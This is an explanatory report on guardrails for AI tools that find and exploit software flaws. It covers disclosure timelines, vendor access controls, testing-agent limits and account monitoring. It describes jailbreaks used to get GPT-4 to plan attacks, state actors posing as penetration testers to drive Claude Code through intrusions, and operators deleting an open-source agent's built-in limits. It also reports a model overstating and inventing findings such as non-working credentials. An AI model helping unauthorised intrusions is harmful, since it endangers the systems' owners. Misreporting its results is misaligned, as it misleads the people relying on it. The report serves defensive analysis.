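# Guardrails on AI tools that find and exploit software vulnerabilities

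## How AI finds and exploits software flaws, and where controls can act

AI systems can now search software for security flaws and write code to exploit them. Software maintainers use this ability to fix flaws, and attackers use it to break in. A guardrail is any measure meant to stop an AI tool from helping attackers. Guardrails can be part of the AI model, filters around it, or rules on who may use it. Because none is certain to work, national cybersecurity agencies also advise organisations on how to protect their systems whatever tools an attacker has.

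### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something the owner did not permit, such as log in without a password. An exploit is the code or sequence of actions that uses the flaw. Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it are separate tasks, and some guardrails allow one but block the other.

A patch is a change to the software that removes a flaw. A flaw that has no patch, usually because the software's maker does not know about it, is called a zero-day. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, uses a slightly different definition, counting a flaw as a zero-day only if somebody exploited it before the patch came out. TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* calls a zero-day an "n-day" once it becomes public. An n-day remains useful to attackers as long as people run the old version.

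A penetration test is an attack on a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. According to NIST's *penetration testing*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, testers often launch real attacks on real systems with the tools that attackers use. Mostly they look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one would. A red team exercise tests an organisation as well as its computers. NIST's *red team exercise* defines it as a simulated attack, under realistic conditions, on the organisation's mission or business processes.

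### One flaw, from discovery to attack

BeyondTrust sells software that IT staff use to control computers remotely. In early 2026 two of its products had a flaw that let an outsider run commands on the server without logging in. An AI tool built by the company Hacktron found it on 31 January, according to Intel 471, a threat intelligence firm. The tool used variant analysis, which looks for code that resembles known flaws, either by comparing what pieces of code do or by studying what earlier patches changed.

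The next step is normally coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies describe the process in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker. The maker confirms it, judges how serious it is, writes a fix, gives the flaw a number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, and then publishes an advisory. Until then, both sides keep the flaw secret, an arrangement known as an embargo. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines coordinated disclosure as a process for reducing the adversary's advantage while the flaw is being repaired. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, however, the agency may publish as early as 45 days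 after first trying to contact a maker who does not respond or will not set a reasonable timetable, whether or not a patch exists.

BeyondTrust moved much faster than that. On 2 February it repaired the copies it hosts for customers, according to the security company Rapid7. On 6 February it issued an advisory with patches that customers who run the software on their own machines had to install themselves. Hacktron had counted about 8,500 such installations that were reachable from the internet and possibly vulnerable, and it withheld the technical details to give their owners time to patch.

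It did not give them much. A patch is itself a clue, since anyone can compare the old version with the new one and see what changed. The running updates in Help Net Security's *BeyondTrust fixes easy-to-exploit pre-auth RCE vulnerability in remote access tools (CVE-2026-1731)* (2026) show how the rest went:

| Date (2026) | Event noted |
|---|---|
| 12 February | Rapid7 has analysed the patch and released a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the exploit |
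| 13 February | Several companies report real attacks |
| 20 February | Ransomware campaigns are using the flaw |

Google's team later found that one group of attackers had exploited the flaw within four days of its public disclosure and five more groups within seven. Counting from the advisory, the first attack came no later than 10 February. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability affecting BeyondTrust* (2026) dates the centre's first notice to 9 February, so an organisation that waited for that notice had perhaps a day before the first attack.

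Attackers exploit only a small share of disclosed flaws, but the number they exploit is rising. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, cites the Google team's figures showing that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and that attackers were seen exploiting 0.23% of the flaws disclosed that year. The team counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. It attributes most of this growth in exploitation to n-days (flaws that are already publicly known), and says only that attackers may be using AI to turn patches and announcements into exploits.

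Flaws that AI tools find may be somewhat more attractive to attackers. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that about 1% of them are exploited, and cites a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck who thinks AI helps vulnerability research more than exploitation for now. The 1% and the 0.23% come from different datasets, so the gap between them is weak evidence. Better evidence is that half of the flaws Google's team attributed to AI allow an attacker to run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. But this is probably because, as the team suggests, researchers point their AI agents at sensitive infrastructure, where the serious flaws are.

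AI may also be making embargoes less effective. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer who knew only roughly what a flaw was about, but whose AI agents found an exploit he could have used well before the public patch. If that little information is enough, an embargo fails as soon as anyone hints at its subject. CISA and its partners already warn that embargoes with many participants tend to leak.

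### Four kinds of tool

Older scanners compare code with a list of known patterns, and programs called fuzzers feed software large amounts of odd input until something crashes. A language model can also look for places where code doesn't do what it is supposed to do. How far the model gets after that depends a good deal on the product built around it.

A user of a chat assistant pastes in code, gets back a text explanation or suggestion, and has to try it out themselves.

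A coding agent works inside a software project, where it reads files, runs programs, checks the results and tries again, sometimes for hours. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, defines agents by their ability to carry out complex tasks and make decisions independently as conditions change. Coding agents increasingly include security functions. OpenAI's agent Codex, for example, can scan code and draft patches.

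A penetration testing agent starts from a running system instead of code. Its operator names the target and sets the limits of the test. The agent then maps the system, tries to exploit the weaknesses it finds, and uses each success to look for more. Technically, this is very close to what an intruder's agent would do.

With a scanning product, the customer connects a code repository, the vendor runs the model out of the customer's view, and the customer receives only a list of flaws and perhaps proposed fixes. One example is Anthropic's Claude Security, which scans code, monitors it for changes and tracks whether anyone has fixed the flaws it found.

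The same model can sit underneath all four.

### What the strongest models can do at the end of 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack practice. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small and weakly defended company. By December two OpenAI models had completed a much harder simulation, Zero Energy, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. Both models solved it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's record at 12 out of 12, with the fastest run taking 5 hours 18 minutes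 and about $50 of computing.

Those runs took place with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so they measure the abilities that guardrails need to block and give little evidence of what an ordinary user could do with the models. Thesis9 adds that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the simulated network. The runs therefore don't show how the models would perform against defenders who respond.

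The best figures on finding flaws, as opposed to breaking into networks, are for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities. The cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%. Rediscovery is easier to score than discovery, and some of those flaws may have been in the models' training data. Stronger evidence comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. One of its engineers said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures in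 code that earlier Claude models had already searched.

### Dual use and authorisation

A request to find flaws in code may come from a maintainer who wants to repair them or from an intruder who wants to break into the machines that run it. The intruder only needs a copy of the code, which anyone can get if the software is open source. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses a similar example, a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The model receives the same text in both cases, and the same list of flaws is useful to both people. Adding "I am the maintainer" does little to help the model distinguish them, because an intruder can type that too.

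People in the field call this capability dual use because it serves both defence and attack. Anthropic distinguishes the two by context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Authorisation comes from the system's owner, and the evidence for it is usually outside the user's conversation with the model. For a penetration test, the evidence is a contract, while for an independent researcher it may be the software maker's disclosure policy. CISA and its partners recommend that such policies contain a "safe harbour" clause, in which the maker declares good-faith research authorised and promises not to take legal action over it. The policy can also limit the researcher to the minimum exploitation needed to confirm a flaw. A model could read a contract or policy if the user pasted it in, but it would still have to take the user's word for who they were.

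Some requests offer attackers a great deal and defenders very little. Anthropic's example is ransomware, and a developer can block requests for it without knowing who is asking. Many other requests are harder to judge. Penetration testers gain access by unexpected means and build exploits, so from the text alone their work looks like an attack. OpenAI concedes that restrictions have created friction for good-faith work. A developer who blocks all such requests hinders many honest professionals, while one who allows them all helps some intruders.

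### Where a guardrail can act

Developers have roughly six places to intervene:

- Training: the developer can leave material about attacks out of what the model learns from, so that the model is worse at them to begin with.
- The model's own refusal: the developer can train the model to turn down clearly malicious requests, such as one for help in stealing passwords.
- A classifier on the traffic: a separate AI system can read requests and answers and block the harmful ones, or hand them to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.2 may not answer.
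- Access: the vendor can check who a customer is and what work they do before giving them a model with fewer restrictions.
- What the tool lets a user see: a scanning product can report a flaw and its repair while keeping the user from steering the model towards an exploit.
- Later review of logs: the vendor can search stored activity for patterns that no single request reveals, and then close the accounts involved.

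Of these controls, only access checks deal directly with authorisation, and they are imperfect because a verified security professional may still attack a system without permission. Refusals and classifiers depend mainly on the text, so they cannot reliably distinguish a maintainer from an intruder. Log reviewers have more text to go on, but the harm may already have happened. Anthropic therefore describes its classifiers as one layer among several, alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. Most of these layers work only while the model stays on the vendor's servers, so they are unavailable for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

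### The defender's side

A guardrail restricts only one tool, so an attacker it blocks can try another vendor's model or use no AI at all. Defenders therefore also work on the systems themselves. Much of this work reduces the attack surface, which CISA's *Explore Terms*, a government glossary, defines as every route by which an attacker could get into a system and do harm. Defenders switch off unneeded services, install patches quickly, and require a second proof of identity at login. Since owners cannot patch everything, they also need other countermeasures, such as signatures that detect attempts to exploit a known flaw.

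These old measures still help against attackers who use AI. GAO describes a widespread attack in February 2026 by a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services. The attacker used stolen credentials to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. A second step would probably have stopped much of the attack, whichever AI services the attacker had chosen. The BeyondTrust flaw suggests that prompt patching helps too. Customers on the hosted version received the fix automatically, four days before the public advisory.

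AI should eventually help here too. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects developers to use these capabilities as they write software, making code harder to exploit than it has ever been. He is an executive at Google Cloud, which sells security products, but he also warns of a "critical window of risk" before that happens, while older software has yet to be fixed. AI tools also add attack surface of their own. Google's team counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026. More than 1,500 of these were disclosed in 2026, and half of that year's total were in frameworks for running AI agents.

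## Up to 2025: controls on hacking tools and on the first AI testing agents

Makers of hacking tools had a dual-use problem long before language models existed. Before the first AI testing agents appeared in 2023, vendors had tried limiting whom they sold to, and governments had tried export rules and criminal law.

### Vetted buyers and cracked copies

Cobalt Strike, a commercial program owned by Fortra, simulates an intruder who is already inside a network, so that an organisation can test whether its security staff would notice. Licences start at $3,540 per user per year, according to Fortra's *Request Cobalt Strike Pricing*. Fortra checks foreign buyers against US lists of prohibited parties and considers, for every order, whether the customer has a plausible use for the program. It makes the trial version worse at evading defences, and it adds a customer identifier to the licensed version's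 output files, which helps trace a misused copy to its buyer.

Asking why a customer needs a hacking tool can catch what an identity check misses. In a post on the Cobalt Strike site, the program's original maker describes a trial request from a detective in a small-town police department. Nothing about the department's identity or location looked wrong, but the staff refused because they could not see why it would need such a program. After an oddly worded follow-up, they looked more closely at the email address, which seemed to belong to an office copier, and concluded that someone had broken into the department's systems. The maker says only that screening reduces the risk.

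MDSec, a British company with a similar product, sells only to customers in countries that its existing export licences cover, and has rejected many more approaches than it has accepted. It admits that criminals could still buy the product through a reseller or a shell company in one of those countries.

Criminals found it easier to use unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike than to deceive its sales staff. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, reports that someone cracked the trial version, which at the time anyone could download immediately, and that unauthorised copies began to appear on dark web marketplaces. According to the UK's National Crime Agency, these became the "go-to" intrusion tool from the mid-2010s, partly because the legal product's free guides and training videos let criminals use it with little skill. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools*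 (2023) linked the ransomware families that used cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Microsoft also saw attackers acting for foreign governments, including those of Russia and China, use cracked copies.

The effort to remove cracked copies of Cobalt Strike began in earnest on 31 March 2023, when a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and a health-sector security group to disrupt the servers behind them. In one week of June 2024, the National Crime Agency and its partners acted against 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end of the week. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) reports that the number of unauthorised copies fell by 80% over two years. The partners had also seized more than 200 domains. On average, a copy was taken down less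 than a week after detection in the United States and less than two weeks after detection worldwide.

Fortra does not explain how it counted the copies, and other figures are less encouraging. In Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), Cobalt Strike accounts for more than half of the control servers linked to offensive security tools in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. Recorded Future attributes the drop partly to a slight decline in detections and partly to its decision to track more tools. Some of those servers presumably belong to legitimate testers, so both sets of figures could be right. But Recorded Future names leaked source code as one reason the tool remains so common, and takedowns cannot reverse a leak. Metasploit came second, with over 10%. Its basic version is free and open source, so there is no buyer to vet.

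### Export rules and criminal law

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, agreed to restrict tools and know-how for "intrusion software", roughly software that defeats a computer's protections. The first American attempt to implement this, proposed in May 2015, failed. The proposal drew almost 300 comments, according to the Federal Register (2022), the US government's official journal. Many commenters thought the restriction on know-how could cripple legitimate research. Their concern was reasonable, because a researcher who explains a new flaw to a foreign software maker may be exporting that kind of know-how.

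The United States renegotiated the controls with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2017, the members exempted know-how shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and narrowed the controls on hardware and software by adding the phrase "command and control". The US rule implementing the controls took effect in March 2022 and was revised in May.

The *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control office, explain that published software is outside the rules and that the new software control covers systems that generate, deliver or command exploits, but not the exploits themselves. Exporters can send these systems to most destinations without a licence under an exception, the current text of which is in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*. The exception does not apply if the exporter "knows or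 has reason to know" that someone will use the tool against a system without its owner's authorisation.

Cobalt Strike falls under a different heading because the US government classes it as encryption software. The licence exception for encryption did not include that condition about authorisation until May 2022, when the bureau added it because exporters could otherwise avoid the condition by building encryption into a tool. The bureau also rejected a company's request to share information with foreign researchers without first checking whether they worked for a government. The bureau thought that dropping this check would give governments of concern access to the tools.

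Criminal law deals with the person who makes or uses the tool. *Computer misuse offences*, part of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, bans making, supplying or obtaining any article with the intention that it help someone commit an offence such as unauthorised access. It is also a crime to supply an article believing that it is likely to be used this way. Many in the security industry feared that this wording, added in 2006, was broad enough to cover their own tools. Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reports that the government published guidelines after they lobbied. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors that some programs have both legitimate and criminal uses. The EU's directive, quoted in the British explanatory note *Section 42*, applies only if a person supplies the tool "without right" and intends it to be used for a crime.

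The test of belief is awkward for anyone who supplies a popular tool to strangers, because a few of the many customers will probably be criminals. A court can test for intent and authorisation because it can hear evidence about them months later, but a chat assistant has to answer within seconds, usually with only the conversation as evidence.

### Usage policies and trained refusals

Companies that offered chat assistants to the public in 2023 and 2024 relied heavily on usage policies and trained refusals. A usage policy forbids uses such as writing malware, but it has an effect only if the company notices a breach and acts on it. A refusal takes effect immediately. Developers trained models to refuse at a late stage of training by rewarding them for declining harmful requests, often based on people's ratings of the models' answers. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022,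 the model also criticised its own answers against written principles.

Refusals soon got in the way of security research. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) reports that the developers of AutoAttacker, an experimental testing agent from 2024, got GPT-4 to plan attacks on virtual test networks by using jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its guardrails.

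*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) surveyed 20 testing frameworks published between 2023 and 2026 and found a conflict in every one between the purpose of the test and the underlying model's safety filtering. The survey used published designs and ran no tests, so it shows that the conflict was common but not how often a model refused a tester's request. Most of the frameworks ran on models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now far out of date. Outside testers measured wrongful refusals by newer models in late 2026.

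### Limits built into testing agents

A testing agent runs commands, so judging the text of a conversation is not enough. T Y and Nath use the term "policy proximity" for the tiny difference in meaning between a command the agent may run and one it may not, which might differ only in the target's address. Developers therefore put some limits into ordinary program code around the model, where a clever prompt cannot remove them. NeuroSploit, an open-source agent, has several of these limits. Dos Santos tested it on a practice version of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions in a company network.

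The most basic limit is a fixed list of permitted targets. Without one, an agent that follows whatever it finds can easily move from a client's network into somebody else's. By default, NeuroSploit blocks actions against anything not on the list, and it also recognises addresses written in unusual forms.

A list is not evidence of permission, however, if the operator writes it, as happened in the NeuroSploit study. Some services could ask for proof that the user controls the target, for example by giving the user a code to publish on the website. That would keep strangers from pointing the agent at any site they liked, but it would not stop an intruder who had already taken over the site. The check is also hard to apply inside a company network, where many machines have no public address. Control is weaker evidence of permission than a contract, since an employee may run a server without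 the authority to approve an attack on it.

Another control is human approval. In PentestGPT, a framework from 2024, a person checks the agent's proposed actions before they take effect. NeuroSploit requires authorisation only for steps that change the target, such as altering an account's settings, and it records the original state so that it can later confirm it has restored it. Checking every action is safer but loses much of the benefit of automation, and some developers left out human checks. T Y and Nath list no human oversight for ARACNE, AutoAttacker, HackSynth or HackingBuddyGPT. NeuroSploit also ran without human intervention throughout the study, so any approval it needed must have been in place before each run began.

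Isolated execution means running the agent's tools in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the tester's computer. If the agent runs a harmful command or picks up a malicious file, the damage should stay inside the sandbox. Isolation does little to protect the target, because the agent still has to be able to reach it.

Rate limits prevent the harm an agent can cause by making too many attempts. Many networks lock an account after several failed logins, so an agent that guesses passwords carelessly can lock a client's whole staff out of their computers. NeuroSploit must read the network's lockout policy before it starts, and then makes one guess per round. This limit would also help an intruder avoid detection, because many locked accounts would reveal the attack.

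NeuroSploit also limits how much proof it collects. To show that it could copy the network's password data, it copies only the entry for one unimportant account. Researchers who follow disclosure policies similarly exploit a flaw no further than they need to.

Finally, an audit log records what the agent did, so that a client can reconstruct a test that went wrong. NeuroSploit links its log entries with hashes, short digital fingerprints. Each entry depends on the one before, so a later change to an old entry visibly breaks the chain. This is unusually careful for the field. T Y and Nath found little research on standard ways to audit such agents or to log who authorised what.

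### How 20 frameworks compare

T Y and Nath sort guardrails into six classes according to the part of the system they protect. For each class they name the main weakness in each framework:

| Class of guardrail | What it protects | Main weakness recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The data from which the model first learns | All 20 depend on the model's maker and cannot check its protections |
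| Fine-tuning | Later training, including training to refuse | The same, for all 20 |
| Inference | Requests, answers and other text the model reads while in use | Safety filtering conflicts with the purpose of the test in all 20 |
| Memory and knowledge | Stored notes and documents the agent looks up | 13 use information whose origin they do not verify |
| Coordination | Messages between cooperating agents | All 11 frameworks with several agents lack checks on which agent to trust |
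| Tools and execution | Commands the agent runs | Ambiguous commands can lead to unsafe actions in all 20 |

The comments on individual frameworks are more useful than the ratings, which are nearly uniform. HackingBuddyGPT is the most exposed of the single-agent systems because it runs commands directly on a machine without validating them. PentestGPT's human check reduces unsafe actions, but memory and the authorisation of tool use remain weak. CAI gives an attacker the most points of entry because it accepts many different models and outside plug-ins. Incalmo separates its components, which limits how far a compromise can spread.

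Some of the ratings are questionable. HackSynth and VulnBot can run on Llama 3, an open-weight model that users can retrain, yet they get the same rating as frameworks tied to a vendor's closed model. One table lists PenHeal as a system that looks up documents, but another marks guardrails on memory and knowledge as not applicable to it.

A larger limitation is that T Y and Nath focus on outsiders who subvert the agent, for instance by planting text on a target machine that the agent mistakes for instructions. This is a serious danger, since a hijacked testing agent could attack someone who never agreed to a test. But a framework with excellent guardrails in all six classes could still work for a criminal who installed it himself. The survey does call for finer authorisation checks before an agent uses a tool, but these would compare the agent's actions with a policy that the criminal could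 write.

### Who can remove the limits

Nearly all the limits inside these agents work only if the operator wants to obey them. A professional with a contract has good reason to, since a target list prevents an expensive mistake and a log helps settle disputes with the client. Someone who wants to break in can delete the target check, approve every step in advance and throw the log away. Criminals had to crack Cobalt Strike, whose maker was trying to stop them, but NeuroSploit's source code is public. Its operator sets some of its limits, including the one on destructive actions, in a settings file.

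dos Santos cites an earlier argument that properties such as enforced authorisation and a tamper-evident record belong in the software around the model, because a model should not plan, carry out and judge its own actions. Against accidents this is convincing. A fixed check gives the same answer every time, whereas a model may forget an instruction halfway through a long test. Against deliberate misuse it is a poor arrangement whenever the operator also runs that software. The same checks would be much harder to remove from an agent that a vendor hosted on its own servers, where the customer could not edit the code and the vendor kept the log.

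When people run an agent themselves, the only part they don't control may be the model, along with any guardrails its vendor applies. But they can easily change vendors. In the study, NeuroSploit ran nine models from six companies and needed no adaptation to switch between them.

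## 2025 and early 2026: reported misuse and the monitoring of accounts

A vendor that runs a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it and close the accounts of those who attack other people's systems. AI companies publish some of the cases they find this way, and these reports are a large part of the public evidence on how attackers use commercial models. The main case from 2025 is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected that September.

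### The 2025 espionage campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

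The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, together with ordinary open-source penetration testing tools, and presented the work as legitimate security testing. Once a person had entered a target, the agent mapped the network, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen credentials and sorted the data it copied. People mainly approved moves from one stage to the next, such as from reconnaissance to attack. In one example, a person spent between two and ten minutes reviewing work that had taken the model one to four hours.

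Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace and pattern of the requests, which at the peak numbered in the thousands and arrived several per second. Claude also took in far more data than it produced as text, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for someone to read. These patterns are good evidence that software sent most of the requests, but weaker evidence for the percentage, because Anthropic does not explain what it counted as a unit of work and could not see what the operators did outside Claude.

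Outside security researchers doubted the figure when the report appeared. They also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as an attacker's internet addresses, that other defenders can look for in their own logs. Without them, outsiders could do little to check the attribution to China or link the campaign to intrusions they already knew about. Anthropic's next large report on misuse, in September 2026, included indicators for several cases.

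The model also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is probably smaller now, given that two OpenAI models completed the Zero Energy simulation without human help in late 2026.

### How monitoring works

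A single request to scan a computer could come from a penetration tester, but it is much harder to find an innocent explanation for an account that spends several days scanning a bank, a chemical company and a government ministry, and then tries stolen passwords on all of them. Anthropic says it eventually detected GTG-1002's attack because the activity was sustained.

The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them.

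Investigators deciding what a suspicious pattern means can use evidence from outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) is a case study of users who were trying to develop malware. The company linked them to Russian-speaking criminal groups because they had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for those groups. A classifier given only requests and answers would not have had this evidence.

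Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. GTG-1002 scored 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. The main difference was that GTG-1002 had built software that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another.

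A better sign was what people asked the model to do once they were inside a network. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used it for lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others), but their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Part of this difference comes from the scoring method, which counts how much the model contributed to the harm.

Anthropic is developing signals to detect long chains of autonomous steps. These should help find campaigns like GTG-1002's, but a legitimate testing agent such as NeuroSploit also works through an attack step by step. An investigator may therefore still need to find out whether the target's owner agreed to the test.

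### What happens after detection

Anthropic investigated GTG-1002 for ten days. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Notifying victims matters because a ban takes away the attacker's AI tool but doesn't remove the attacker from a network. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had handed its access to some networks to other teams, which could presumably have continued without Claude. Victims who know about an intrusion can change passwords and look for hidden ways the attacker could get back in. Other companies and authorities can use shared indicators to search for the same attacker elsewhere.

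All this may come too late for the first victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report, describes how criminals breached a software company and went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another case, they took about three hours to turn one stolen token into full control of a victim's cloud systems. An investigator who began work the next morning could have protected later victims, but not these two.

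Monitoring also requires records to search, and providing them was one use of the 30-day data retention rule that accompanied a public model in June 2026. To act sooner, Anthropic has added checks to its most capable models that immediately block some requests, including those for ransomware or mass data theft. For dual-use requests, the company may need to see more of the user's activity before it can judge.

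### Two attacks that others discovered

The two examples in GAO's report on AI and cybersecurity come from industry reporting, and in both cases a company other than the AI vendor found the attacker.

The February 2026 attack, which exploited weak passwords, matches one described in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. GAO mentions "several devices", but AWS counted more than 600 FortiGate security devices that the attacker accessed in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. AWS thinks the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group trying to make money.

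The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools. The attacker once gave a service the complete internal layout of a victim's network, with working credentials, and asked how to reach more systems. AWS does not name the services or report whether they detected the misuse. AWS found the campaign because the attacker had left plans, stolen data and source code on a publicly accessible server.

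AI seems to have helped this attacker target more systems more than it improved the attacker's skill. According to the attacker's notes, attempts repeatedly failed when services were patched or the necessary connections were closed. The attacker could not fix exploits that did not work, and usually moved on to an easier target.

GAO's other example, from June 2026, is a malware-testing laboratory that the security company Sophos discovered. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* reports that an unusual machine in a customer's environment had raised alerts about malicious files in a test folder. The files belonged to a project, presented as a red team project, to develop malware that could get past endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which watch computers for signs of an attack. According to GAO, the attacker had AI agents look for new techniques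 in published security research, try them in test environments and report the results.

People still supervised the work. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes another tool from the same project, which explored company networks. It resembled an AI agent, but it selected its next steps from predefined workflows and did not use a language model to do so.

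### Later company reports

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its main cyber cases involve very different kinds of attacker:

| Attackers, as Anthropic describes them | Reported activity |
|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Targeted more than 20 organisations; AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it |
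| Chinese-speaking espionage group, including two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations; one automated workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Stole data from companies and demanded payment; through one software provider they reached about 200 of its customers |
| One French-speaking political activist | Tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14 |
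| Russian-speaking criminal | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days; tried and failed to get access to an unreleased Claude model |

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. All the cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This is weak evidence that the stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos work, because those two models were available for only part of the period and Anthropic could count only the misuse it detected.

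The reports disagree somewhat about whether AI gives attackers new abilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) concluded that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster and do not gain new offensive capabilities from the company's models. Anthropic's conclusion 11 months later was similar in one respect, in that it found the attacks relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen credentials and unpatched devices, and that AI had mainly reduced the labour involved.

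But the Chinese-speaking group also used Claude to find previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product, and confirmed them in its own laboratory. The French-speaking activist developed an exploit for an undocumented flaw and used it against at least four websites. These attackers used AI for some of the work of a skilled vulnerability researcher, so OpenAI's 2025 conclusion no longer covers everything attackers do.

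In May 2026, Google reported its first case of a zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI, though not with its own model, Gemini. The criminals were planning to use the exploit on a large scale. It bypassed the second login step in a popular administration tool, but the attacker still needed a valid password. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and may have prevented the attack. Its evidence for the use of AI includes the many explanatory comments in the code and an invented severity score. These are better evidence that a model wrote the exploit than that a model found the flaw.

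Google's other reports describe increasing automation. The November 2025 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun using malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case from the tracker's September 2026 edition, in which attackers used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. The November edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were increasingly using frameworks in which several agents work together autonomously.

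### What the numbers can support

A well-documented case can show that somebody used a model in a particular way and that the safeguards did not stop them in time. Estimating how common such misuse is would require knowing how many attackers the companies missed.

Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of their study and 56% in the second. They accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also chose their 832 accounts from a larger number of banned ones because these had enough detail to analyse, so the sample may not be typical. Their figures still support the narrower conclusion that Anthropic was seeing more accounts whose users asked for help inside networks they had apparently already entered.

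The reports also do not establish how much harm would have happened without AI. Anthropic tries to judge how much a model added to an attack's speed, scale and depth, but it cannot observe the same attacker working without the model. The February attacker's many failures suggest which tasks the AI services could not do for someone with little skill.

Some of the evidence comes from the attackers themselves. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which mostly covers scams and influence campaigns, OpenAI warns that it could not verify what scammers had typed about their earnings. Criminals may exaggerate about break-ins too. Anthropic treats one group's statement that it could control home car chargers as a claim, not a finding.

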